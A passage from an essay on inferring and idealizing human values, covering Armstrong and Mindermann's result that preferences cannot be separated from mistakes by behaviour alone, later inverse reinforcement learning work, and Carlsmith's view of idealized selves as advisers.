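The agent may not need the exact number, however. By running programs for longer, it can keep improving its lower bound for the probability p, although it can't tell how close the bound is. If it could abandon the process and press the button today for a certain 10, it should do so, because p is less than 1. If the alternative were a certain 3, it would need to know whether p is above 0.65. Running programs could eventually confirm this but could never rule it out.

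Demski later said he had set up a false dichotomy. He had combined three separate points: that beliefs can apply directly to propositions, that values can too, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange if they do. Kosoy's example mainly affects the third point. Someone could accept the example and still agree with Demski that people value a holiday or a friend's recovery without having a value for every possible arrangement of particles.

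### Separating values from mistakes

Theorists of idealized advisers usually correct a person's mistakes before asking what she wants, so they must be able to tell her mistakes from her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this cannot be done from her behaviour alone.

They describe a person by her reward function and her planner. The reward function, R, represents her values by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only her behaviour, p(R).

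Suppose that the traveller drives a round trip of 870 miles, although her table contains one of 850 miles. Each of these accounts fits what she does:

- She wants the shortest trip and plans well, but not perfectly.
- She wants to make exactly this trip and plans perfectly.
- She wants the longest trip and plans extremely badly.
- She wants nothing in particular and would make this trip whatever her values were.

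Watching her make other journeys would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and show that every possible reward function is still compatible with her behaviour. The proof requires only a planner like the one in the last account, which ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

A scientist would normally prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both R and p. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The second and fourth accounts need little more than that, so they are about as simple as possible. The first is probably more complicated because it has to separate what she wants from how she goes wrong.

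Simplicity does not rule out the opposite values either. The first account becomes the third if one reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse it back before planning. This adds only a few instructions and leaves her behaviour unchanged. The argument is partly informal, since a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the first account is the shortest.

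An idealized version of her, with perfect planning, would drive 850 miles under the first account, 870 under the second, and the longest possible route under the third. More computing power makes the choice of account more important, because a better planner pursues the wrong values more effectively. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about an AI that knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

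Yet people often agree that someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about one another that observation alone cannot justify, which they call normative assumptions. For example, if the traveller sees the shorter route and says she wishes she had found it, we take her remark as evidence that she made a mistake. Because the remark is itself behaviour, we need an assumption about what such remarks mean.

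Later work still needs assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats the result and mentions a 2019 method that learns from examples where both the reward function and the behaviour are known. This can work for chess, where the rules specify what counts as winning, but nobody has a collection of known answers for what someone wants from life.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a milder ambiguity that remains even for experts who plan well. Suppose a traveller gains 5 extra points whenever she enters a town and loses them when she leaves. If she counts later points as much as earlier ones, every round trip has the same total as before. Her best route is therefore unchanged, and we cannot tell from her behaviour whether she cares about the extra points.

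*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out how to get what they want. It assumes only that the average loss from their errors shrinks towards zero in the long run. An observer can then learn which action they prefer in each situation, but in general nothing more about their preferences. The observer can learn more by assuming that they choose each option with a probability that depends on its value. The paper points out that this assumption does not describe bounded people well, because it requires them to estimate the values perfectly.

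Strong assumptions can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. It is reasonable to assume that people mostly know what they are doing on ordinary journeys. The assumption is much less reasonable for decisions whose consequences they have not worked out, which are the decisions where an idealized adviser would be most useful.

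### Who gives the improved self its authority?

In 2021, Carlsmith examined the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. People have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, and the idealization is supposed to turn these into definite values. It would be unnecessary if a person's values were already written down inside her, as a programmer might write "maximize paperclips" into a machine, because we could read them. On this view, the idealization procedure determines what a person's values are, so a theorist can't choose a procedure on the grounds that it preserves them.

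Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its favourite world, in which complicated patterns of light bounce between microscopic mirrors. It tells him that the patterns are a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He cannot understand why. By assumption, he would agree if he became this being, but he is not sure that this settles whether the being is right. A novel, for example, might turn him into an egoist without telling him anything false, and he could still wonder whether it had taught him something or only changed him.

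He considers three ways to choose a procedure, and finds problems with each:

- The theorist could use a standard that does not depend on the person, such as full information. But facts alone do not resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake, and the order in which she learned them might affect her conclusions.
- The theorist could follow her present views about how to improve herself. These may conflict too, and she might favour a method that shuts out evidence and keeps her from discovering her mistakes.
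- The theorist could follow the views she would have after improvement. This is circular, and bad procedures can approve of themselves. Brainwashing that made someone want only paperclips could also make her glad of the brainwashing.

There is also no obvious stopping point. If ten copies of her think for a thousand years, a hundred could think for a million and check their work.

Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are best seen as possible advisers, with only as much authority as a person chooses to give them. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow such a self. On this view, the woman who stops believing in ghosts partly creates her new values when she decides what to keep. She can still make mistakes about how to get what she wants. If nearly every plausible improved version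 of her would reject some way of life, such as eating as many bricks as possible, she also has good reason to reject it.

The opposing view is that the answer is already fixed. A person has, in effect, a procedure for working out her values, and an unbounded reasoner would only have to run it. Her uncertainty about what she wants would then be logical uncertainty, as in Yudkowsky's account of rightness. This view explains why people who change their minds about morality often feel they have discovered an earlier mistake.

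Its defenders need to explain what makes one procedure a person's own. Carlsmith points out that her reflections might depend on the weather, her breakfast or which book she read first. Even if her brain determines what she would conclude in each set of circumstances, we still don't know which circumstances count.

A defender can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to the same conclusions. She may add that she should act as if they do. If they agree, she gains by following them, and if they don't, no answer is better than another, so she loses nothing. But if the procedures disagree, someone with firm convictions may give up what she cares about most in favor of the result of an arbitrarily chosen procedure.

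How far the procedures would agree is partly an empirical question, and nobody has tested it for reflection that lasts centuries. With enough computing power, one could run every procedure and compare the results, but if they disagreed, the comparison would not show which result was hers.
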